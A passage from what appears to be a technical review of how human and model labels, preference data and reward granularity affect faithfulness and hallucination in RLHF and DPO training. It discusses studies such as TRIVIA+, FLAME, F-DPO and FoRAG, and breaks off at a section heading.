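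Random mistakes would produce this pattern. If each annotator is right 81% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two annotators will agree on about 69% of answers, because a mistake by either one usually makes them disagree. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with each of them 81% of the time. GPT-4, at 77% agreement, could therefore be more accurate than a single annotator, although the study had no independent set of correct labels to confirm this.

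High agreement between people and a model is easier to reach in a narrow field. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) compared GPT-4's labels with existing human labels for questions about a Jeep owner's manual. The two sets of labels matched for 93% of answers and 95% of marked passages. Most of those answers were supported, which raises raw agreement, and a car manual leaves less room for interpretation than the open web.

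### Smaller units help until the boundaries matter

Annotators in Cai and colleagues' study agreed more about sentences than about whole answers. In Niu and colleagues' study, however, they agreed less about marked passages than about whole answers.

A label for a whole answer combines many small judgements. If two annotators agree on each sentence with probability 0.931, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every sentence of a five-sentence answer with probability

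$$0.931^5 \approx 0.70$$

That is almost exactly the 69.5% that Cai and colleagues found, but the match is partly luck. The Chinese answers in their experiments averaged roughly 550 to 650 tokens, which probably means more than five sentences, and ten sentences would give only 49%. Agreement on whole answers can exceed this simple prediction because disagreements probably cluster in difficult answers, which leaves more answers with none. Two annotators who object to different sentences also still give the answer the same label.

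Asking for exact passages has the opposite effect. If one annotator marks all eleven words of the ultrasound advice and another marks only "best", they agree that the answer contains an error but disagree about where it begins. Asking for the type of error adds another decision, and Cruz Blandón and colleagues' figures fell sharply when they counted it. A yes-or-no label for each sentence avoids both problems because annotators make one small judgement at a time and the boundaries are set in advance.

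Sentence labels also prevent a mistake people make when judging a whole summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models label every sentence in four collections of summaries, then scored each summary both by its lowest sentence label, as the definition requires, and by the average of its labels. The average correlated better with the existing whole-summary labels for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

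One of the two clear results comes from HaluEval, which Ding and colleagues list as annotated by ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about human annotators. The other comes from a mixed set of summaries, where all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of the disputed sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful. The samples are small, but they suggest that some whole-answer labels record a general impression.

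### TRIVIA+: trained annotators and long documents

Chen and colleagues at Amazon give the most detailed account of label quality. Their TRIVIA+ collection, released in May 2026, contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions about supplied documents, and 1,123 of the answers are unfaithful. The documents are unusually long, averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. To find more errors for the same money, the researchers selected questions on which the strongest model's answer shared few words with the known correct answer.

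Eighteen annotators, all fluent English speakers, received two rounds of training, audits of their work and detailed feedback. At the end of the training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed on a label, it was right 89% of the time.

These two numbers are at most weak evidence that the annotators sometimes made the same mistake. If two people are each right 77% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right in 59% of cases and both wrong in 5%. The labels they agree on should then be right about 92% of the time. The reported 89% is lower, but the gap is small and the 77% is approximate.

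Chen and colleagues then collected several votes per sentence. For the first third of the data, they began with two annotators, added two more if the first two disagreed, and added another two if there was still no clear majority. They then used the Dawid–Skene model (1979) to estimate each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement, and removed several of the least reliable annotators. Three annotators labelled each remaining sample. Each sentence received the majority label, and each answer received the strictest label given to any of its sentences.

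An LLM judge matched the final labels for 74.9% of the answers. This can't be compared directly with the 77% figure for a single trained person, because the researchers measured the two at different stages and perhaps on different units.

Automatic detectors did worse with long documents. Chen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The LLM judge scored 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on documents over 5,000. A detector they had fine-tuned on human labels fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Part of the drop may be because unfaithful answers were rarer for long documents (28%, compared with 40% for short ones), which tends to lower F1. The human labels for long documents may also contain more mistakes, so a detector could be marked wrong when it was right.

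The researchers also tested how bad labels affect a detector. They corrupted 15% of the training labels in four ways: with an LLM judge's labels, with all the minority votes of selected annotators, with minority votes picked at random, and with random flips. The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.663 when trained on clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 when trained on the corrupted ones. Scores changed even less for detectors that saw only a few labelled examples in their prompt.

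This modest loss weakens one part of the case against noisy labels. The paper's introduction states that content-dependent noise hurts detection significantly, unlike random noise, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two. The experiment tests detectors that classify finished answers. Label noise can do more damage in RLHF, where training can push the policy toward answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

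### Telling mistakes from real ambiguity

The TREC study by Thakur and colleagues contains clear examples of careless judging. Trained judges from NIST, the American standards institute, assessed about 11,000 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage as fully, partly or not supported. In one example, two sentences claimed that an age difference had contributed to Taylor Swift's breakup with Jake Gyllenhaal, and that her relationship with Joe Jonas had been easier. The human judge chose full support, although the cited passage, as quoted, is about Gyllenhaal and contains nothing about Jonas. GPT-4o chose partial support, which fits the definition better.

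When people worked from scratch, 56% of their labels matched GPT-4o's. On a different set of topics, where they could see GPT-4o's label first, 72% matched. The model may have helped them notice details, or they may have deferred to it. To investigate the discrepancies, another person carefully re-judged 537 pairs. This person's labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (kappa of 0.27) than with the original human labels (kappa of 0.07). Both values are low, but the difference suggests that many of the original disagreements were human mistakes.

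Rereading the source can also resolve an apparent ambiguity. According to one summary, the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. Of four annotators on an earlier project, two had marked the sentence as questionable and one as a harmless addition. Ding and colleagues reread the article and found that the summary was wrong, because the record was for five holes-in-one by all players on the same day.

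Such mistakes remain even after elaborate checking. Ding and colleagues used two researchers in the field as annotators, gave them a quiz, had each label reviewed and ran five language models to look for errors. In their acknowledgements, they still thank a colleague for correcting dozens of annotation errors.

More votes reduce mistakes of this kind as long as most annotators get the item right. If each is right 77% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three will be right 87% of the time and a majority of five 92%. But if 60% of annotators would overlook a particular error, extra votes make the wrong label more likely and also make it look more certain. A majority of three will miss the error 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 will miss it 85% of the time.

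Clearer instructions help when annotators apply different rules. In a first pilot, Cruz Blandón and colleagues asked three annotators to choose from a list of error types for ten English answers, and agreement was very low. A shorter list raised agreement to an AC1 of only 0.45. After studying the disagreements, the researchers gave annotators a flow chart of questions, had them choose a broad label before a detailed reason, and let them mark a sentence as "challenging to determine". Agreement on the broad labels rose to 0.81, and in the finished collection it was between 0.84 and 0.93.

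The extra label probably did little to raise agreement. Annotators used it for at most 3.2% of the sentences in any language, and agreement was still between 0.72 and 0.91 in a larger follow-up with five annotators per sentence and no such label. That follow-up is also better evidence than the headline figures, which come from only ten questions per language. The flow chart may not be the only reason agreement was high. A language model highlighted passages that might support each sentence, and annotators who look at the same highlighted passage will tend to agree, even if they all overlook another passage.

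Agreement on the detailed reasons stayed low despite this work, and Cruz Blandón and colleagues conclude that the task has an "irreducible subjectivity". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports a similar view with a statistical model of text labelling. It finds more errors on ambiguous items when labels are compared with a shared consensus, but when each annotator's labels are compared with that person's own later judgement, most disagreement comes from stable differences between annotators. Labelling more examples will not stop a strict reader and a lenient one from disagreeing about "cooked onions".

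A developer can settle many such cases with instructions, for example by ruling that null means "unknown" or that annotators may not use outside knowledge, and then training everyone to follow the rule. This makes the labels consistent, but the rule still has to suit the product. A medical assistant might need the strict reading of the ultrasound advice, while a tool for casual questions could accept the loose one.

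When a sentence remains open to two readings, a developer can record the disagreement in the label instead of choosing one verdict. The loss for a faithfulness reward model accepts any label *r* between 0 and 1, so if three of five annotators call an answer supported, its label can be 0.6. Collecting five labels per answer instead of two would raise the earlier $100,000 budget to $250,000. A label of 0.6 is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the sentence has two fair readings or that three annotators overlooked an error.

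## What an overall preference leaves out

When annotators choose the better of two answers, truth affects the result only if they notice an error and count it heavily enough.

### Why an honest annotator may choose the false answer

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that was asked when Nokia announced its 3510 phone. The model answered October 2002 and added that the phone was popular, with a compact design, a colour display and customisable covers. The correct date is March 2002. A competing answer might be one short sentence with the right month.

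Annotators who don't look up the date see two equally plausible months. The longer answer reads as if its writer knew the phone well, so choosing it is a reasonable guess. Annotators who do look up the date will probably choose the short answer, because the user asked only for the date. But if the user had asked for a description of the phone, even annotators who looked up the date might choose the longer answer, because it has several useful details and only one wrong month.

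Annotators can prefer a false answer because they miss the error or because they think the answer's other qualities outweigh it. Giving annotators sources and more time helps them notice errors, but only different instructions change how much weight they give the errors they notice.

Suppose three of four annotators skip the search and pick the longer but false answer, and the fourth picks the correct one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices best when the false answer scores log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 points higher.

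### What overall ratings reflect

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different errors lower people's ratings. The study used 900 product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions. Four models wrote most of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, refusals of reasonable requests, and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting information in the request. Inconsistency is close to unfaithfulness.

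The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the marked errors. Each weight is the expected drop in the rating when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight, and factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they were so rare (under 1% of texts) that the regression could hardly have detected an effect.

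The regression's weight for factual errors is roughly the share of raters who notice an error multiplied by the points they deduct for it. Almost all raters notice a refusal, but a wrong date is easy to miss. Because the regression can't separate the two factors, the low weight for factual errors doesn't show that raters cared little about truth.

Annotators also marked factual errors less reliably than refusals. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Even the 0.64 may overstate their reliability, since two annotators who each marked 16% of texts at random would score about the same. Random marking mistakes push a regression weight towards zero, so poor measurement may explain part of the gap between the weights for refusals and factual errors.

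A further test suggests that a bad first impression affects how people judge facts. The researchers sometimes showed annotators a text that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators marked more factual errors in these off-topic texts, even though the texts were no less true and the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style and collected 1,500 new texts. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the researchers checked a sample of about 300 themselves.

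| Hidden instruction | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the tone became more confident, crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors and the researchers marked more. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks would learn to treat a confident tone as a sign of truth. The researchers knew what they were testing, and their percentages come from only about 60 texts per style. Chance could explain the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%, but not the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious texts probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

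The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at the rate they were paid, they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking two texts. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on both. Those who gave overall ratings earned £0.30 a pair, which implies less than a minute and a half, and were not asked to check anything. By comparison, Wu and colleagues' annotators needed about six minutes for one short answer.

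Confident texts also received higher ratings. Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complex language. These correlations don't show which quality influences the other, since a good answer may strike people as more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers used them to control the tone. Authoritative texts received slightly higher ratings than ordinary ones, and cautious texts received the lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals would lower ratings regardless of tone.

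If annotators reward confidence, RLHF should make models more confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. But Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF, received higher quality ratings and was less assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

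The study used crowdworkers without special training and models from 2023. Trained annotators would probably catch more errors. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, so overall ratings don't necessarily measure factual accuracy any better as models improve.

### Longer answers with more false claims

Raters in the same study also preferred longer texts, up to the point where the texts became repetitive. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, examined what happens when a model trains on preferences that favour detail. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and then trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common substitute for the reinforcement learning step. DPO adjusts the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For each pair it computes

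$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\phi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The margin *m* measures how much more strongly the policy favours the winner than the starting model did. The loss falls as *m* grows, whatever the reason the winner won.

The fine-tuned model produced the pairs for ordinary training by scoring its own answers for how well they followed the instruction. These pairs stand in for human preferences. To count true and false facts, the researchers used FActScore, which automatically splits a text into small facts and checks each one.

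| Model | True / false facts per biography | True / false facts per answer to other factual requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 |
| With ordinary preference training | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 |
| With the FLAME method | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 |

Ordinary preference training made the model more helpful as judged by GPT-4, which preferred its answers to the fine-tuned model's 73% of the time. It also made biographies 22% longer and added, on average, 3.5 true facts and 8.2 false ones to each. About 70% of the added facts were false, compared with 56% of the facts in biographies written before this training.

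On the other factual requests, by contrast, preference training added 6.2 true facts and 5.6 false ones per answer. The share of correct facts rose, but users would see more false statements. Longer answers are less accurate only if the model has learned less about the added details than about the rest. This is likely for obscure people. The biography of the little-known actor Marianne McAndrew, for example, became more detailed but contained many errors.

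Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta trained on human preferences, produced 43.6 false facts per biography, more than any of these models. Its other training data also differed, so RLHF may not be the only reason for the higher count.

Lin and colleagues fixed much of the problem by scoring factual accuracy separately. In their method, FLAME, the model first classifies whether a request needs a factual answer, as a history of coffee does but a story about a pig going to the moon doesn't. For factual requests, a second scorer uses retrieved text to estimate the share of correct facts in each of several answers. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form an additional preference pair, unless they differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. The model then trains on these pairs together with the ordinary ones.

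FLAME produced 28.5 false facts per biography, compared with 35.0 for ordinary training, and was about as helpful, winning 51% of comparisons against it. Training the fine-tuned model on only the factual pairs reduced false facts further, to 23.9, but that version won only 41% of the comparisons.

During fine-tuning, FLAME also trains the model on its own earlier answers to factual requests instead of human-written ones. A pilot experiment with the smaller Llama 2 7B motivated this choice. The researchers used answers written with retrieved documents as winners and the model's own unaided answers as losers. The winners had 55% of their facts correct, compared with 39% for the losers, but training on these pairs lowered the model's accuracy from 36% to 24%. Lin and colleagues think the winners contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to make claims about unfamiliar subjects.

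Training a policy on preferences for the truer answer can therefore still make it less truthful. This problem should be smaller in retrieval-augmented generation, because the policy can take facts from the documents in its prompt.

### Putting truth before preference

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents F-DPO, a method that corrects the preference pairs. It labels each answer *h* = 0 if the answer is factual and *h* = 1 if it isn't, then swaps the two answers in a pair if the preferred one is nonfactual and the rejected one is factual. All other pairs keep their order, so the original preference determines the order only when both answers have the same label.

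The researchers began with about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of human and model preferences. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers for factuality, with instructions to count vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as nonfactual, so some swaps may have penalised vagueness instead of falsehood. A language model created additional false answers by adding two or three subtle errors to correct ones.

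The final set contained 45,000 pairs:

- 20,000 with a factual winner and a nonfactual loser;
- 15,000 with two factual answers;
- 10,000 with two nonfactual answers.

Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how many pairs they swapped. Readers can't infer that number from the final proportions, because the researchers balanced the groups and added synthetic answers. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often people prefer a false answer to a true one.

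F-DPO also replaces the margin *m* with $m - \lambda(h_l - h_w)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the labels of the winner and loser after any swap. This subtracts λ from the margin only when the winner is factual and the loser isn't, so for those pairs the policy must favour the factual answer much more strongly before the loss becomes small. The main experiments used λ = 100.

The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

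| Model | Before training | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models and reduced them in the two that hallucinated most to begin with. Perhaps preference training helps a weak model avoid obvious mistakes but leads a more careful one to add details that are more likely to be wrong, though seven models are too few to establish this.

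Swapping the pairs helped even without the larger margin. Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate was 8.0% after ordinary DPO and 3.6% after DPO with the swapped pairs. This suggests that some pairs, in their original order, trained the model to hallucinate. It is unclear how often ordinary preference data would do this, because the researchers had changed the mix of pairs.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect its own standards, although its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human judgements. Qwen3-8B's large improvement also disappeared on AlpacaEval, a separate set of general requests, where its hallucination rate was 1.7% before training and 3.0% after F-DPO. A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini for scoring. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on it fell from 50.0% to 47.2% with ordinary DPO and rose to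 58.5% with F-DPO.

### Evidence that RLHF reduces factual errors

Li and colleagues found that RLHF reduced hallucinations in two 7B models, Alpaca and Vicuna. They tested 1,000 questions from five domains and used GPT-4 to extract and judge the statements in each answer. In the open domain, the share of answers with at least one false statement fell from 65% to 55% for Alpaca and from 65% to 54% for Vicuna. In science, that share fell by only about one percentage point for both models, and the share of Alpaca's statements that were false rose slightly, from 13.2% to 13.8%.

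In this experiment, GPT-4 listed the errors in an answer and rewrote it, up to five times, until it found none. The reward model then learned to prefer the corrected version, so unlike in ordinary preference training, the pairs ranked answers by GPT-4's judgment of their accuracy. The trained models also wrote more concisely, while ordinary preference training in FLAME made answers longer. The experiment shows that a reward model and PPO can reduce factual errors when the comparisons are about facts, but it is weak evidence that they can do so with overall preferences.

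InstructGPT is a more direct test, because its annotators ranked answers by overall quality. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. But the version with only supervised fine-tuning produced invented information less often than the final model, so the preference step probably didn't cause the improvement. However, Wu and colleagues' preference-trained baseline made fewer factual errors than the fine-tuned model it started from.

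Overall preferences can therefore contain some information about factual accuracy. Whether training on them reduces errors seems to depend on how many obvious mistakes the starting model makes and whether annotators can spot the subtler ones.

### When preference and truth coincide

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an annotator's choice is a valid measure of preference when annotators understand the question the same way, hold reasonably stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. Annotators often understand "helpful" differently, because it can mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. Their views can also be unstable. People sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

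These conditions don't ensure that annotators prefer true statements. Annotators who all take "better" to mean "more detailed" could give perfectly stable answers and still choose false statements. To make truth decide the comparison, a developer has to give annotators the source and enough time to read it, and tell them to prioritize support from the source.

Some evidence suggests that the order of questions matters. The crowdworkers who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues also gave overall ratings, and almost every kind of error was more strongly related to their ratings than to those from the group that did not mark errors. Checking for errors first probably led them to give errors more weight. But the same people made both judgements, so a general dislike of a text could have led them both to rate it lower and to mark more errors.

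Instructions can't make up for a lack of time or evidence. The crowdworkers who marked errors had explicit instructions to check facts, yet in confident texts they marked errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. None of these experiments varied the source, the time and the instructions separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

A developer could give annotators the same rule that F-DPO applies automatically: choose the supported answer, and consider other qualities only if both answers are supported or neither is. This works well for short answers like the two about the Nokia phone, but two long answers will often both contain an error. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a 20-sentence answer has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence, and both answers will be faulty in 41% of pairs. In those pairs, the rule would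 let annotators choose the more fluent answer even if it had five errors and the other had one.

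## One score for a long answer

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, but a holistic reward gives all of them one score. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model's statement that Alan Turing "was born in 1911 and died in 1954 in New York". The year of death is right, but the year of birth and the place of death are wrong. If the answer gets a low score, training can make the correct year less likely along with the errors.

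Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) defines it as finding which actions (here, the tokens of the answer) caused the observed reward.

### How a score reaches individual words

Let $a_t$ be the token at position *t*, $s_t$ all the text before it, including the question and the passages, and *T* the last position. The two kinds of reward are:

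$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Holistic:}\quad r_t &= \mathbf{1}(t=T)\,\hat{R}(x,z,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \\[4pt]
\text{Segment-level:}\quad r_t &= \sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}(t=T_j)\,\hat{R}_j(x,z,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(t=T)$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. In the segment-level version, the answer has *L* segments, such as sentences, and segment *j* receives its own score at its last position, $T_j$. The last term is the usual penalty for drift. It is the same in both versions and contains no information about facts.

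PPO can trace a final score back to earlier words. Alongside the policy it trains a value model *V*, which reads the unfinished answer and predicts the reward still to come. The credit for a token is its advantage, which in the simplest form is

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the predicted reward falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the policy generates "1911", that token gets a credit of about −0.3, long before the final score. But the value model can lower its prediction at "1911" only if it can detect that the year is wrong. That requires comparing the year with the passages, which the value model has to learn to do from final scores alone.

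The full formula also counts later changes in *V* and later rewards, but their weight is multiplied by about λ for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues tuned λ and chose 0.99 for a single score at the end and 0.95 for scores during the answer. A change or reward 50 tokens later keeps 61% of its weight at 0.99 and 8% at 0.95. When scores arrive soon after the words they judge, the algorithm can give little weight to what happens later in the answer.

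Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, has no value model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if the only reward is for the finished output, every token in an answer gets the same credit.

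Suppose four ten-sentence answers have 10, 9, 9 and 8 correct sentences, and the reward is the fraction correct. The average reward is 0.9. Training reinforces everything in the best answer and discourages everything in the worst, including its eight correct sentences. The other two answers earn exactly the average, so their advantage is zero and training doesn't discourage the wrong sentence in each. Over many groups of answers, wrong sentences turn up more often in low-scoring answers, so training eventually discourages them. With a coarse score, this mainly takes more answers.

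### Ten sentences and one score

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each independently wrong with probability 0.1. The squared correlation between a score and the correctness of one sentence is the share of the variance in that sentence's correctness that the score explains.

Let *c* be 1 if the sentence is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An all-or-nothing score *A* is 1 only if all ten sentences are right, which happens with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. The share it explains is

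$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, A)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(c)\,\mathrm{Var}(A)} = \frac{(0.349 - 0.9 \times 0.349)^2}{0.09 \times (0.349 \times 0.651)} \approx 0.06$$

For the fraction of correct sentences, *F*, both the covariance with *c* and the variance are 0.09/10 = 0.009, so the share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, F)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(c)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)} = \frac{0.009^2}{0.09 \times 0.009} = 0.10$$

An accurate label on the sentence itself explains all of the variance, but learning that an answer failed the all-or-nothing test raises the probability that a given sentence is wrong only from 10% to 15%.

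More samples can make up the difference. Suppose a developer wants to measure whether one way of writing a sentence causes fewer errors than another. Reaching the same precision takes about 1/0.10 = 10 times as many answers with the fraction correct as with sentence labels, and about 17 times as many with the all-or-nothing score. The numbers grow quickly with length:

| Sentences in the answer | Answers with no error | Variance explained by an all-or-nothing score | Variance explained by the fraction correct |
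|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 16% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 6% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

This supports the claim by Cai and colleagues that the problem worsens as answers get longer. But the example is somewhat pessimistic because errors tend to cluster in difficult answers, so a low score is more informative about each sentence. An all-or-nothing score also loses less information when errors are rare. If each of the ten sentences has a 1% chance of being wrong, the all-or-nothing score explains 9.6% of the variance, almost as much as the fraction correct, because an answer that fails usually has just one wrong sentence. Some automatic checkers produce all-or-nothing rewards, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes as sparse but robust.

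A pairwise preference carries even less information, at most one bit, because it has only two possible outcomes. If 10% of sentences contain errors, correct labels for a ten-sentence answer carry about 4.7 bits, and labels for both answers in a pair carry about 9.4. Annotators may have to read all twenty sentences whether they label each one or only choose the better answer.

People have to label the examples used to train the reward model, so ten times as many labels cost ten times as much. Once trained, the reward model can score extra answers from the policy without any human work, so a coarse reward adds only computing time during policy training.

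### Marking errors instead of choosing answers

Wu and colleagues compared fine-grained feedback with ordinary preferences. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers to ambiguous questions, with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The model then answered about 2,850 more questions, and 15 annotators who had passed a screening test marked three types of error:

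- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons;
- facts that the passages contradict or don't support, for each sentence;
- missing information, for the whole answer.

The researchers trained a reward model for each type. The factuality model takes the question, the passages and the answer, and gives each sentence of the answer +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. For PPO training, the researchers combined the three rewards with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. As a baseline, the same annotators compared pairs of answers, considering every error they could find, and the researchers trained a single reward model on about 15,000 of these comparisons.

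The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the preference model predicted 57.2% of the annotators' choices. These are different tasks, so the gap overstates the advantage of sentence labels. About 68% of the sentences in the training data had no factual error, so a model that always predicted "no error" would score about 68% on similar data. Guessing between two answers would score 50%. The factuality model therefore beat its baseline by about 10 points, and the preference model beat its baseline by about 7.

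The completeness model is a closer comparison because it also chooses between two answers, and it was right 70.9% of the time. But its training pairs came from a rule based on the annotators' corrections, and a rule is probably easier to predict than people's overall judgements.

The factuality score is the share of test sentences in which the factuality reward model predicts no error. It was 0.749 for the fine-tuned model, 0.781 after training on overall preferences and 0.816 after fine-grained training. This measure is biased towards the fine-grained policy, which was trained to score well on the same reward model. Human evaluation on 200 test questions produced the same ranking, with the fine-grained policy making the fewest factual errors. Annotators judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 39 cases and less complete in 19, with ties in the rest. On overall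 quality, the fine-grained policy won 61 comparisons and lost 49, a difference that could be due to chance.

Each kind of annotation took six minutes. In that time, an annotator either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in all six possible pairs, so fine-grained feedback covered a quarter as many answers.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coarseness, because the two rewards also measure different things. An overall preference covers relevance, completeness and anything else the annotators cared about, while roughly half of the fine-grained policy's rewards concerned facts.

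A second experiment in the same paper tested the effect of reward timing alone, though on toxic language rather than factuality. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an automatic detector scored the results. One policy received the detector's score for the finished text. The other received, after each sentence, the amount by which that sentence had changed the score. These changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant, so both policies earned the same total for the same text. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores, even though the texts were at most 48 tokens long. The researchers tuned the drift penalty separately for each policy so that both would produce about equally fluent text.

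### From whole answers to subclaims

Cai and colleagues tested finer scores on much longer answers and for faithfulness alone. In their method, FoRAG, a model labels the whole answer, each sentence, or the subclaims within each sentence. The subclaim labels are combined into one score for the sentence, so the policy receives one reward per sentence in both finer versions.

They also tried reward models that score each token separately. Only the total for a sentence or answer has a label, so the model has to learn how to divide that total among the tokens.

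The table shows the share of answers in which GPT-4 found no unsupported statement. The policy was Llama 2 7B, which the researchers had already fine-tuned to write structured answers.

| Labels | Chinese test, one score per segment | Chinese test, one score per token | English test, one score per segment | English test, one score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 65.8% | — | 79.8% | — |
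| Whole answer | 75.6% | 72.4% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Sentence | 80.7% | 78.1% | 87.9% | 86.0% |
| Subclaim | 82.2% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% |

On the Chinese test, the holistic reward raised the share of fully supported answers by 9.8 percentage points, 60% of the 16.3-point gain from the subclaim version. On the English test, it achieved 56% of the subclaim version's gain. Moving from sentences to subclaims made little difference, adding six correct answers out of 398 in Chinese and three out of 272 in English.

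Token scores did worse in every comparison. Cai and colleagues suggest that these models overfit. Dividing a score among hundreds of tokens may also add guesses without adding information, since the labels stay the same. With whole-answer labels, the token version did slightly worse (72.4% compared with 72.9% in Chinese) than a simpler method that uses no reinforcement learning and makes faithful answers more likely and unfaithful ones less likely.

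Much of the gain from factuality training made up for a loss in an earlier step. Before the model learned to write structured answers, 80.9% of its Chinese answers were fully supported. The new style made answers more coherent but reduced this share to 65.8%, and the best factuality training raised it to 82.2%. The same training raised the share for the model with the old style from 80.9% to 86.2%.

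The evaluation may also favour the trained models. GPT-4 judged the test answers, and the paper's description of the training labels doesn't name the model that produced them. If it was GPT-4 or a similar model, some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's standards, as in the F-DPO study. This would probably inflate all the gains, and it could inflate those of the finer versions more because the GPT-4 test also checks answers segment by segment.

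Finer labeling also produces more labels, and they may be more accurate because a judge that reads one sentence at a time is less likely to overlook an error. The experiment can't separate these effects from the benefits of better credit assignment.

### The same feedback, given once or in parts

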